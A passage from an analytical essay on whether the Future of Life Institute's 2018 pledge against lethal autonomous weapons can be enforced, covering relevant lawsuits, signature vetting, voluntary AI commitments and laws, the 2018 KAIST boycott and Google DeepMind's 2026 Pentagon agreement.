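The Second Circuit took a similar view in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had published general statements about integrity and its efforts to comply with regulations. Regulators later found serious failures in its Medicare business and barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers for a time. The court ruled that a reasonable investor would not have relied on these generic statements as assurances that Cigna was following the rules.

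The 2018 pledge's promise that "we will neither participate in nor support" certain activities is more definite than the general statements about integrity in either case. A listed company that signed it while secretly building an autonomous weapon would have misled people about its plans. But a company that signed sincerely and changed its mind in 2027 would have made no false statement in 2018. An investor would also have to show a loss, which might be difficult if the weapon sold well.

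Few of the organisations that signed have shareholders who could bring such a claim. The Future of Life Institute (2018) named six of them in its launch statement, and only Google DeepMind and Clearpath Robotics were companies. Clearpath was privately owned, and DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is publicly traded but did not sign.

### Suing Google over "Don't be evil"

Rebecca Rivers, Sophie Waldman and Paul Duke, three former Google engineers, sued the company in November 2021. Google had fired them two years earlier for allegedly breaching its data security policies. According to Silicon UK's *Google Settles Lawsuit With Fired Engineers*, they claimed that Google had breached their employment contracts by failing to honour its motto, "Don't be evil". They said the motto had obliged them to protest against Google's work for US Customs and Border Protection, and that Google had retaliated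 against them for doing so.

In WHYY's *Ex-Google workers sue company, saying it betrayed ‘Don’t Be Evil’ motto*, the workers' lawyer, Laurie Burgess, answered the objection that nobody can define "evil" by arguing that juries interpret all sorts of contract terms. She said the motto "must have meaning" because Google told employees in their contract that it could fire them for ignoring it.

The engineers had a much better argument than anyone could make about the pledge, because they had a contract with Google. Their work and pay supplied the consideration, so they only had to show that the motto was part of the contract. An employee of an organisation that signed the pledge could try a similar argument if the employer had written the pledge into its code of conduct, but a signature on FLI's page would not by itself make the pledge part of that code.

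No judge decided whether Burgess was right. The Verge Today reported in 2022 that the engineers had dropped the lawsuit as part of a wider settlement with Google.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI got much further. He had helped found it as a non-profit in 2015 and had given it about $38 million, according to the 2026 court order in FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California. He claimed that they had promised to keep OpenAI non-profit and open source, and had then built a commercial business with his money.

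Nobody had written these terms into a formal agreement. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she noted that there was no contract or gift document apart from a series of emails, Courthouse News reported. She called each side's chance of winning a "toss-up". Two months later, Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Elon Musk, et al., v. OpenAI, Inc., et al*, ruled that the emails did not amount to an express contract. She let Musk argue that the founders' conduct had created an implied contract, but he dropped that claim in October 2025 after she made him choose between it and a claim of unjust enrichment.

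Musk based a claim under California's false advertising law on OpenAI's public founding statement, the part of the dispute that most resembles a published pledge. In the statement, posted on its website in December 2015, OpenAI promised to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim. By Musk's own account, he had agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, so the December statement could not have persuaded him, and he had also helped to write it. The signatories of the 2018 pledge would face a similar problem if they sued one another, because most of them presumably opposed autonomous weapons before they read it.

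The private assurances mattered more. In September 2017, according to the court order on FindLaw, Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI without "a firm commitment to stay" a non-profit. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, and Brockman also gave assurances. But that November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he didn't want to say they were committed. He was considering a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose, and wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

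Under California law, someone who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it. If they have no such intention, they have misstated a fact, and a person who reasonably relied on the promise and suffered a loss can sue for fraud. Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes could be read as evidence of an intention to deceive, and let the fraud claim go to trial. She had already rejected the idea that the assurances were puffery, which is roughly how the judges in the Cigna case saw the insurer's statements. The difference seems reasonable, because Musk had asked particular people for a commitment before he would give more money, whereas Cigna had addressed general remarks to everybody.

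A signatory who never meant to keep the 2018 pledge could be guilty of the same kind of deception. The claimant would need evidence as good as Brockman's notes and would have to show that they had suffered a loss themselves. The claim would fail if the signatory had been sincere in 2018.

Musk also claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. In California, a charitable trust needs property, a charitable purpose, and a giver who showed an intention to create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor can sue to enforce one, and that a trial should settle whether Musk had attached terms to his donations to OpenAI. Signing the pledge could not create such a trust, because the signatories gave FLI no property. Musk, however, had given FLI money for AI research in 2015. If FLI had spent it on something unrelated, he might have been able to sue as a donor, with a much stronger claim than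 his signature gave him.

Much of the argument in the three-week trial in Oakland was about whether Musk had sued in time. He had to sue within three years of when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrongs. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on profits, according to the Daily Journal.

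On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot.

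The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The verdict still stood in December 2026, but it did not settle whether Altman and Brockman had made a binding commitment. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jurors that Musk's money came with no strings attached, according to Michigan Public (2026), but they never had to decide whether she was right.

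## Who checked compliance, and how could a signatory withdraw?

Nobody had the job of checking compliance with any of the three texts. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) checked that signatories were real people who had meant to sign, but not what they did afterwards. Signatories could ask FLI to delete their names, but FLI had no procedure for ending a commitment or for telling other people that it had ended.

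### From the form to the list

People sign the 2018 pledge by entering a name in a form on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website. According to its *Privacy Policy*, FLI collects names, email addresses, professions and "accolades" from people who sign its letters, and publishes everything except the contact details. FLI states no conditions on the pledge's page about who may sign for an organisation.

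The Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2016) explains how it checks signatures on its list of people who signed the 2015 letter. It verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its "data vetting team" review the names it publishes. It marks some signatures as "verified", meaning that FLI has been in direct contact with the person or that the person has declared online that they signed. FLI includes the same explanation on its list for the July 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. Both pages are dated February 2016, but FLI may have added the explanation years later.

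"Verified" beside a name means only that FLI has confirmed that the person signed. If the signatory is a robotics professor, for example, FLI knows no more than anyone else about what her laboratory builds.

For the Asilomar principles, the Future of Life Institute provides a "signature corrections" email address for people who believe the institute added their signature in error or who have other concerns about how it appears. For the 2015 letter, the institute named only Tegmark, as the contact for questions.

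### If a signatory broke the pledge

Suppose again that a drone company signed the pledge in 2018 and starts selling an autonomous weapon in 2027. FLI has no monitor who would notice, and the company doesn't have to file reports. The news would probably come from a journalist or the company's own advertising.

A rival who saw the advertisement could complain to FLI, but FLI has published no complaints procedure, so nobody would have to ask the company for its side or reach a decision. If FLI investigated anyway, the pledge's wording would be its only definition of a breach.

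The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it. FLI could criticise the company publicly or remove it from the list of signatories if it decided that the company had broken its word. Removal would be an odd punishment, because people who looked the company up later would find no sign that it had ever made the promise.

FLI also set no date for reviewing the pledge. At a review, signatories could have said whether they still stood by their promise, and the organisers could have settled what "support" means. Without a review, readers of the list cannot tell a student who signed in 2018 and now works for an arms company from one who signed and has turned down military work ever since.

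Compliance checks and a way to withdraw matter much less for the 2015 letter, because its signatories gave an opinion and made no promise. The list still includes Stephen Hawking, who died in 2018, which is fine because he did hold the opinion. One of the Asilomar principles does call for AI systems to be safe and secure, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". But this applies to the systems, and FLI made no arrangement for verifying what the signatories did.

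### Taking a name off

In its privacy policy, FLI tells people to contact it if they want their name removed from an open letter. This appears in a passage about personal data, alongside the rights to request a copy of that data or have it erased, and is much like the right to leave a company's mailing list.

A signatory of the pledge can disappear from the list without a date, a reason or an announcement. Governments that leave the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), by contrast, have to notify the UN and stay bound for at least another year, which gives the other parties time to prepare.

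Deleting a signatory's name would not end the promise either, because FLI cannot release anyone from it on the public's behalf. Someone who had their name deleted in March and started designing an autonomous weapon in April would still have broken their word.

A withdrawal procedure would therefore have weakened the pledge, since "we will not do this unless we give a year's notice" is a smaller promise than "we will not do this". But it would have made the list more useful, because readers could have assumed that the companies still on it had not withdrawn. It might also have encouraged a signatory with doubts to say so openly.

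There is no well-known case of anyone publicly asking FLI to remove their name from any of the three texts. Some may have asked privately, and FLI doesn't publish a record of removals. Someone could compare old copies of a list with the current one, but a missing name might mean a withdrawal, a merged duplicate or a false signature.

### False signatures on the pause letter

FLI's identity checks failed badly in March 2023, when it published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates were near the top of the list before the letter's official release, so Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop work.

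Both signatures were fake. Anthony Aguirre, an FLI founder, told Gorrell that FLI had removed them and "tightened our vetting process" as soon as it found out. Altman's name reappeared after the official release, and the rapper Ja Rule seemed to have signed too. FLI stopped displaying new signatures so that its checkers could catch up. By then several people who worked in AI had told Gorrell that some of the names shocked them and that they didn't trust any of the list because it was "basically impossible to vet".

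Asiae's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, drawing on Guardian reporting, also named Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun among the false signatories. LeCun had signed the 2015 letter, so his name would have looked plausible, but he wrote on Twitter that he did not support the new one.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) blamed the fake signatures on the letter being shared on social media too early, which let people maliciously add names before FLI was ready. FLI said it had improved its process and that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine. It didn't give the same assurance about the rest of the list, which eventually grew to more than 31,000 names.

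FLI concluded that it needed to check identities and moved towards confirming well-known names directly. The organisers of a later statement, the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, used an outside signing service. Under Survival and Flourishing's *Privacy Policy* (2023), this service may let users rate whether other signatories are who they claim to be, and how notable they are. These ratings might help with a list of over 134,000 people, which no small team could check by hand, but they don't cover how signatories behave.

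A false name does more harm on a pledge than on a letter, because it attributes a promise to someone who never made it. On a letter it misreports an opinion, which the person can correct with a tweet, as LeCun did. If a journalist in 2027 accused an engineer of breaking the 2018 pledge, the engineer might reply that somebody else had typed her name, and FLI would need its old emails to show otherwise.

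The pause letter's signatories called for a "verifiable" pause by laboratories but did not explain how anyone would verify it, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. In its answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computing power. An inspector could at least try to measure computing power, but the 2018 pledge has no equivalent quantity to measure.

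### What an inspector would have had to see

In April 2020, less than two years after the pledge, 59 researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). They observed that ethics principles were not binding, that it often wasn't obvious how to act on them, and that outsiders were poorly placed to judge whether a developer had followed its own principles. They compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, technologies and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of its publicity about safety.

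Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. They recommended research into third-party audits, records of how developers had built and used safety-critical systems, and precise measurements of the computing power behind a project. They also suggested paying outsiders who found safety flaws or bias, and warned that some important claims can't be verified.

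A single sales brochure for an autonomous weapon would show that a company had broken the pledge. Compliance is much harder to confirm because the company promised not to do something, so someone would have to monitor all its work for as long as the pledge applied.

Military secrecy would have made compliance even harder to check, because a monitor would have learned least about the signatories closest to weapons work. An engineer on a classified project could commit a crime by telling FLI what she was working on, even if the project had nothing to do with autonomous weapons.

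Much of the relevant software also has civilian uses. A program that detects pedestrians for a car could help a drone detect soldiers. Even in a weapon, whether the system requires human approval may depend on a setting that the customer can change. An inspector at the factory could find that a drone always required approval, and the army that bought it could turn off that requirement a month later.

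Most signatories are individuals who usually don't control the organisations they work for. An engineer can describe her own tasks, but she can't let an auditor into her employer's files, and she may not know what customers do with her code. If she reported no violations, her report would be honest but not very informative for these reasons.

These are good reasons not to send inspectors, but weaker reasons to do nothing. FLI could have written to the companies on the list once a year, asked whether they had developed or sold any lethal autonomous weapons, and published the answers and the names of those that didn't reply. This would not have required checking thousands of individuals.

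A company could have lied in its reply, but it would then have made a false statement of fact, even if it had signed sincerely. Investors or customers it misled would have had a stronger legal case, though they would still have had to meet the law's other conditions.

### Marking the White House commitments

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 also had no monitor, but outside researchers later tried to check compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covered all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated content.

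The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to break them down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched the documents each company had published up to the end of 2024, and used an AI search engine to help find more. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, so the companies controlled the evidence.

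The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

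The scores are better evidence of how little an outsider could find out than of how many promises the companies had broken. A company that scored zero may still have kept its word, and it might have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its models. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, and noted that only one of the eight commitments was about reporting to the public. Apple had also signed just five months before the cut-off date.

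Some of the wording made compliance hard to score. The companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would count as empowering a team or how much would be enough. Other commitments didn't suit every signatory. For example, some of the companies that committed to protecting model weights mostly don't develop models.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also recommended that commitments suit the companies making them and that the public be able to verify the results. For instance, a company might publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each commitment. Wang and colleagues hoped such reports would help show whether companies had changed anything because of their commitments, which the scores can't establish.

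The 2018 pledge has a more definite goal than the White House commitments, since "neither participate in nor support" the manufacture of a kind of weapon is more specific than "empower". But compliance with it is harder to check. The researchers' method would hardly work, because it relies on what companies publish, and few publish anything about weapons they have decided not to build, so a robotics firm that kept the pledge perfectly might well score zero.

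### Frameworks, laws and auditors

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several continents promised to publish frameworks describing how they would measure the risks of their most advanced models and which risks would be "intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't reduce its risks enough. This second promise resembles the 2018 pledge because both are promises to refuse to do something. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* repeated Ars Technica's observation that it was unclear how anyone would hold the companies to account. Outsiders can at least compare a company's conduct with its published framework, although the company writes the framework itself.

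The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act, which applies to them whether they sign or not. Those that sign the safety chapter send their frameworks and reports on their riskiest models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of such models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

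California took a different approach in SB 53, enacted in September 2025. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about how they follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. The company still writes the promise, but the state can enforce it without proving that there was a contract, that anyone relied on the promise, or that anyone lost money. Those requirements were the main obstacles to enforcing the 2018 pledge.

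The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is closer to the older statements. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump signed the two-page text with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text leaves open the possibility that the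 measures could later become law.

In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised them before. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

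The 2018 pledge could also fairly be called "morally binding". But the accord's signatories have since accepted deadlines, whereas FLI never set any. On 3 December 2026 they met the government's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire their outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027.

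The deadlines are loose. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, Stan noted. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. The companies also choose and presumably pay their own auditors. That is normal in financial auditing, but financial auditors work to detailed standards and can lose their licences. The accord's auditors don't yet face comparable standards or penalties.

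The table compares these arrangements with the pledge.

| Text | What signatories or companies report | Who checks | Penalty | End or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 pledge | Nothing | Nobody | None | No end date; FLI deletes names on request |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Information about their models, but no regular account of compliance | Nobody officially; Wang and colleagues did so from outside | None of its own | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues |
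| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Published safety frameworks | Mainly the companies themselves | None of its own | No exit procedure |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Frameworks and model reports, sent to the AI Office | The AI Office | Fines under the AI Act | The Act still applies to a company that leaves |
| SB 53, 2025 | Published frameworks; incidents, reported to the state | California's authorities | Up to $1 million per violation | None, because it is a law |
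| White House accord, 2026 | Internal and external audit reports, sent to the board | Auditors whom the companies hire, and a board committee | None; "morally binding" | None reported |

The White House commitments of 2023 have the clearest end point of the voluntary texts. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The 2018 pledge has no similar sentence, so it is unclear whether the promise lapses once there are strong laws.

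### The case for doing without

FLI had some good reasons to leave out rules on compliance and withdrawal. Non-binding agreements are quicker to adopt than binding ones, according to *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from K4DD, a British research service on development and diplomacy. They also have no built-in penalty for non-compliance, which makes it easier to attract participants and to adapt the agreement when the technology changes. States, businesses and civil society groups can all join them.

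The first two advantages clearly apply to the pledge. FLI could launch it with over 160 organisations already signed up, while the accord had six companies and the Seoul commitments had 16. If FLI had asked for annual reports and access for auditors, a university would probably have sent the pledge to its lawyers, and many individuals would not have signed. Some organisations that fully intended to keep the promise would also have declined because they didn't want the paperwork.

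Monitoring might also have been a poor use of FLI's money. The organisers wanted governments to pass laws against autonomous weapons, and a long list of signatories helps with that even if nobody checks what each one does. While the states with the largest armies had made no pledge, spending years inspecting small robotics firms would have been strange.

Adaptability is a weaker argument for the FLI pledge than for government guidelines. A government body can revise its guidelines at its next meeting, but FLI couldn't change the pledge without asking more than 5,000 people whether they still agreed. A review date would have made the pledge more adaptable.

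The main reply is that a longer list means less if signing requires nothing of the signatories. Wang and colleagues write that voluntary measures without monitoring can give "the illusion" of significant action by a company that changes nothing. This also hurts sincere companies, because outsiders cannot tell them from insincere ones. A modest check would have given the companies willing to accept it some evidence of their sincerity.

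An agreement can come with a way to assess states without being binding. UNESCO's recommendations on the ethics of AI apply to all 194 of its member states and aren't legally binding, but UNESCO also works with individual states to assess how ready they are to govern AI, as K4DD describes. This is very different from an inspection, since the state cooperates in its own assessment, but it does produce a report that people can read.

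FLI could have kept the one-line form for individuals and asked a little more of organisations, such as a named contact, a yearly answer to one question and public notice if they withdrew. It would probably have lost some of the 160 organisations. Those most likely to drop out had signed without much thought or expected to want military contracts later, and the list would have been more useful to governments without them.

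## What happened when a pledge was tested?

FLI did not check compliance, so researchers who wanted to hold anyone to a promise about autonomous weapons had to do it themselves. In April 2018, three months before the pledge, a group of researchers secured a promise within days from a South Korean university that had not signed any letter or pledge. Google DeepMind signed the pledge, but in 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use DeepMind's models for any lawful purpose. DeepMind has given no well-known explanation of how that agreement is consistent with the pledge.

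### The boycott of KAIST

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened a research centre on AI and defence with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company. The Korea Times reported that the two were joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms. Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* lists the products the newspaper mentioned, including an AI-based missile, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters.

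Walsh and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots each wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin. Stuart Russell told Hsu that, as far as he knew, neither got a reply. Russell contacted a former president of KAIST, who knew nothing about the contract. After two weeks Walsh proposed a boycott and asked other researchers to sign a letter announcing it.

Conn (2018) reproduced the letter in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*. The signatories said they would boycott "any part of KAIST" until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". They would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research projects. The organisers counted 56 signatories, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell. No signatory is listed at a South Korean institution, so they were not risking their own jobs or their relationships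 with immediate colleagues.

Walsh released the letter on 4 April, and KAIST answered within hours, according to a Reuters report on NDTV. A press inquiry may have helped prompt the answer, since Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) noted that KAIST made its denial after the magazine had contacted it.

Shin said that KAIST did not have "any intention" of developing lethal autonomous weapons. This described only its plans in April 2018, which could change. But he also promised, in almost exactly the words that the boycotters had asked for, that KAIST would not conduct research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

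Walsh kept the boycott in place for a few more days. He told Times Higher Education that Shin had left "some questions unanswered" (*Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, 2018). Fortune (2018) reported that he was still broadly satisfied. He consulted the other signatories, and they ended the boycott on 9 April. In TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*, Walsh pointed out that he had asked for assurances in private more than a month earlier; KAIST gave them publicly the day after he announced the boycott.

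### What KAIST kept

KAIST gave up very little. On 5 April it said it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research (Park, 2018, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*). It also removed the news of the centre's opening from its website. Shin's assurance left all four of the centre's projects in place: a command system, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training, and object tracking.

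Walsh was still puzzled by the submarines. He told Reuters it was unclear how anyone could establish meaningful human control over an unmanned vessel that was underwater and unable to communicate. If it carried torpedoes, it would have to choose its targets alone or wait until it surfaced to fire. KAIST described the project only as navigation, and an unarmed submarine mapping the seabed wouldn't raise this problem. But the same software could steer an armed vessel, and neither Shin nor the boycotters had defined "meaningful human control".

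No outsider is known to have inspected the centre. Russell told Hsu that the assurance was "the best we could hope for" unless KAIST repudiated the contract, and that many signatories thought they would need to monitor the work to see whether Shin had meant it. They announced no plan to monitor it, and there is no well-known public account of what the centre went on to build. KAIST stayed in defence research. Its security institute's website lists agreements from 2021 with the air force and with Hanwha's space business. Neither is evidence that Shin broke his promise, because he had ruled out only one kind of weapon.

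KAIST showed some signs of taking the matter seriously. *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (Jun, 2018) reports that by June it had created an ethics subcommittee on AI and had invited Walsh to lecture on the arguments for and against autonomous weapons. But KAIST may never have meant to build such weapons. Park reported that the phrase about a global competition came from a press release, and people who write press releases exaggerate. If so, the boycotters won a public promise but did not change any research.

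Ronald Arkin, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory (Crowder, 2018). The boycott was hard on KAIST's other researchers, who had nothing to do with Hanwha. But Shin was responsible for all of them, and he would have had less reason to act quickly if the boycott had covered only the laboratory.

### DeepMind's promise and Google's principles

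Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the terms of sale ruled out military or intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2018, DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed FLI's pledge.

Google made a separate promise that year. After almost 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to do AI work for the Pentagon, Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. This promise was broader than FLI's pledge because it also covered weapons under full human control, but it was Google's own policy and the company could change it at any time.

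On 16 May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. They didn't name a specific military, but they linked to a report about one of Google's cloud contracts.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the clauses on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The announcement, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. That month, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), he said that capable models were now widely available and that "Western democratic values are under threat", so Google had a duty to help where it could. He still didn't think that "we should have lethal autonomous weapons", though he added that some countries were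 building them.

Two months later Hassabis said in Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that "Nothing's changed about our principles". Turner replies that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Hassabis's remark was plainly wrong as a description of the published text. He may have been thinking of the general test he had described to Axios, that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh the risks of harm. That test lets Google decide case by case what the old clause had settled in advance.

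Turner thinks the 2025 change itself "appear[s] to violate" FLI's pledge. This seems too strong, because a company that drops a general rule against weapons has not yet supported an autonomous weapon. The change did make FLI's pledge more important, because DeepMind could no longer point to a stricter rule at Google.

### The agreement with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. More than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep Google's models out of classified military work, according to Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026).

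Google signed a deal with the Pentagon on 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful governmental purpose", which Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* describes as the same terms that OpenAI and xAI had accepted. The deal amends a $200 million contract under which the Pentagon already used Gemini, the family of models that DeepMind builds, on unclassified systems. The amendment extends that access to classified networks, which the Pentagon uses for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

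The Decoder, drawing on reporting by The Information, quotes a clause in Google's contract with the Pentagon under which the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". But Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the clause on weapons has no legal weight because it only marks such a use as unwelcome, and the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead.

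Google's public position uses much the same words. Its spokesperson Jenn Crider said the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" that nobody should use AI for "autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) presents this as one of Google's red lines and reports critics' complaint that it rests on language that doesn't bind anyone.

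Google's red line is also weaker than the pledge DeepMind signed in 2018. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, noted that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to step in between the choice of a target and the order to fire. If a drone chose its own human targets while an officer monitored a dozen such drones from a control room, the Pentagon could call that appropriate oversight, but the drone would still be a lethal autonomous weapon under the pledge. The Pentagon could therefore comply with Google's red line and still use Gemini in a weapon that DeepMind had promised not to support.

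### Did DeepMind break its promise?

Whether DeepMind broke the pledge depends mostly on the undefined word "support".

The case against DeepMind is that it keeps building a model that Google supplies to a military that has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons, and Google has no right to object to how the military uses it. Suppose a gunsmith who has promised never to support poaching sells rifles to a man who says he may poach one day. The gunsmith writes "not intended for poaching" on the receipt and agrees to have no say in what the man shoots. If the man does poach, the gunsmith can hardly say he had nothing to do with it. Some people would think he broke his promise as soon as he handed over the rifles.

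DeepMind could reply that having a general contract does not mean it is participating in any particular weapon. Soldiers can use a language model to summarise reports, write software or order spare parts, and there is no public evidence that anyone has built Gemini into a lethal autonomous weapon. If selling a general tool to an army counted as support, the firms that supply the army's electricity and spreadsheets would be supporting such weapons too. The Next Web also reported that Google pulled out of a Pentagon contest on drone swarms, which suggests that it turns down some work closer to the weapons themselves.

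DeepMind's pledge was about its own work, whoever sells the result, and its own staff train and improve the model. DeepMind could correctly add that Google made the agreement and never signed the pledge, but that only shows that Google did not break the FLI pledge.

The comparison with electricity is weaker than it looks, because an electricity company has not promised anything about autonomous weapons and its product does not help a drone recognise a person. Still, nobody has shown that DeepMind participated in making such a weapon. If "support" means only knowing help, DeepMind would also have to know that the Pentagon had put Gemini into a weapon to count as supporting it, which it may never learn because the work is classified. A company that took its promise seriously would at least have wanted a contract that let it find out or that forbade the use outright.

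### Explain, renounce or quit

Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, spent months trying to stop the agreement. He called the final terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" on X (Fortune, 2026). He left on 9 June and published his essay in July.

He thinks a signatory who remains at Google should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit. He objects to signatories who keep the credit for signing and say nothing.

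Turner's demand is reasonable even if DeepMind's defence is correct. Signatories who think a general contract isn't support can say so in a paragraph and let readers judge the argument. Even if a contract is confidential, they could still say what they think "support" covers. Signatories who have changed their minds can say that too, which would partly make up for the pledge's lack of a withdrawal procedure. Quitting is much harder, but Turner asks for it only from people who can't honestly do either.

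Some signatories may believe that they do more good by staying. A senior researcher who resigns over one contract has no say in the next, and the replacement may care less. Turner doubts that staying gives them much influence. He argues that if Google's ethically minded executives could not get a single binding provision into this agreement, they are unlikely to do better later. His challenge is fair but not conclusive, because outsiders can't see the contracts that an executive has quietly prevented. Still, staying doesn't excuse silence, since an executive can stay and explain why.

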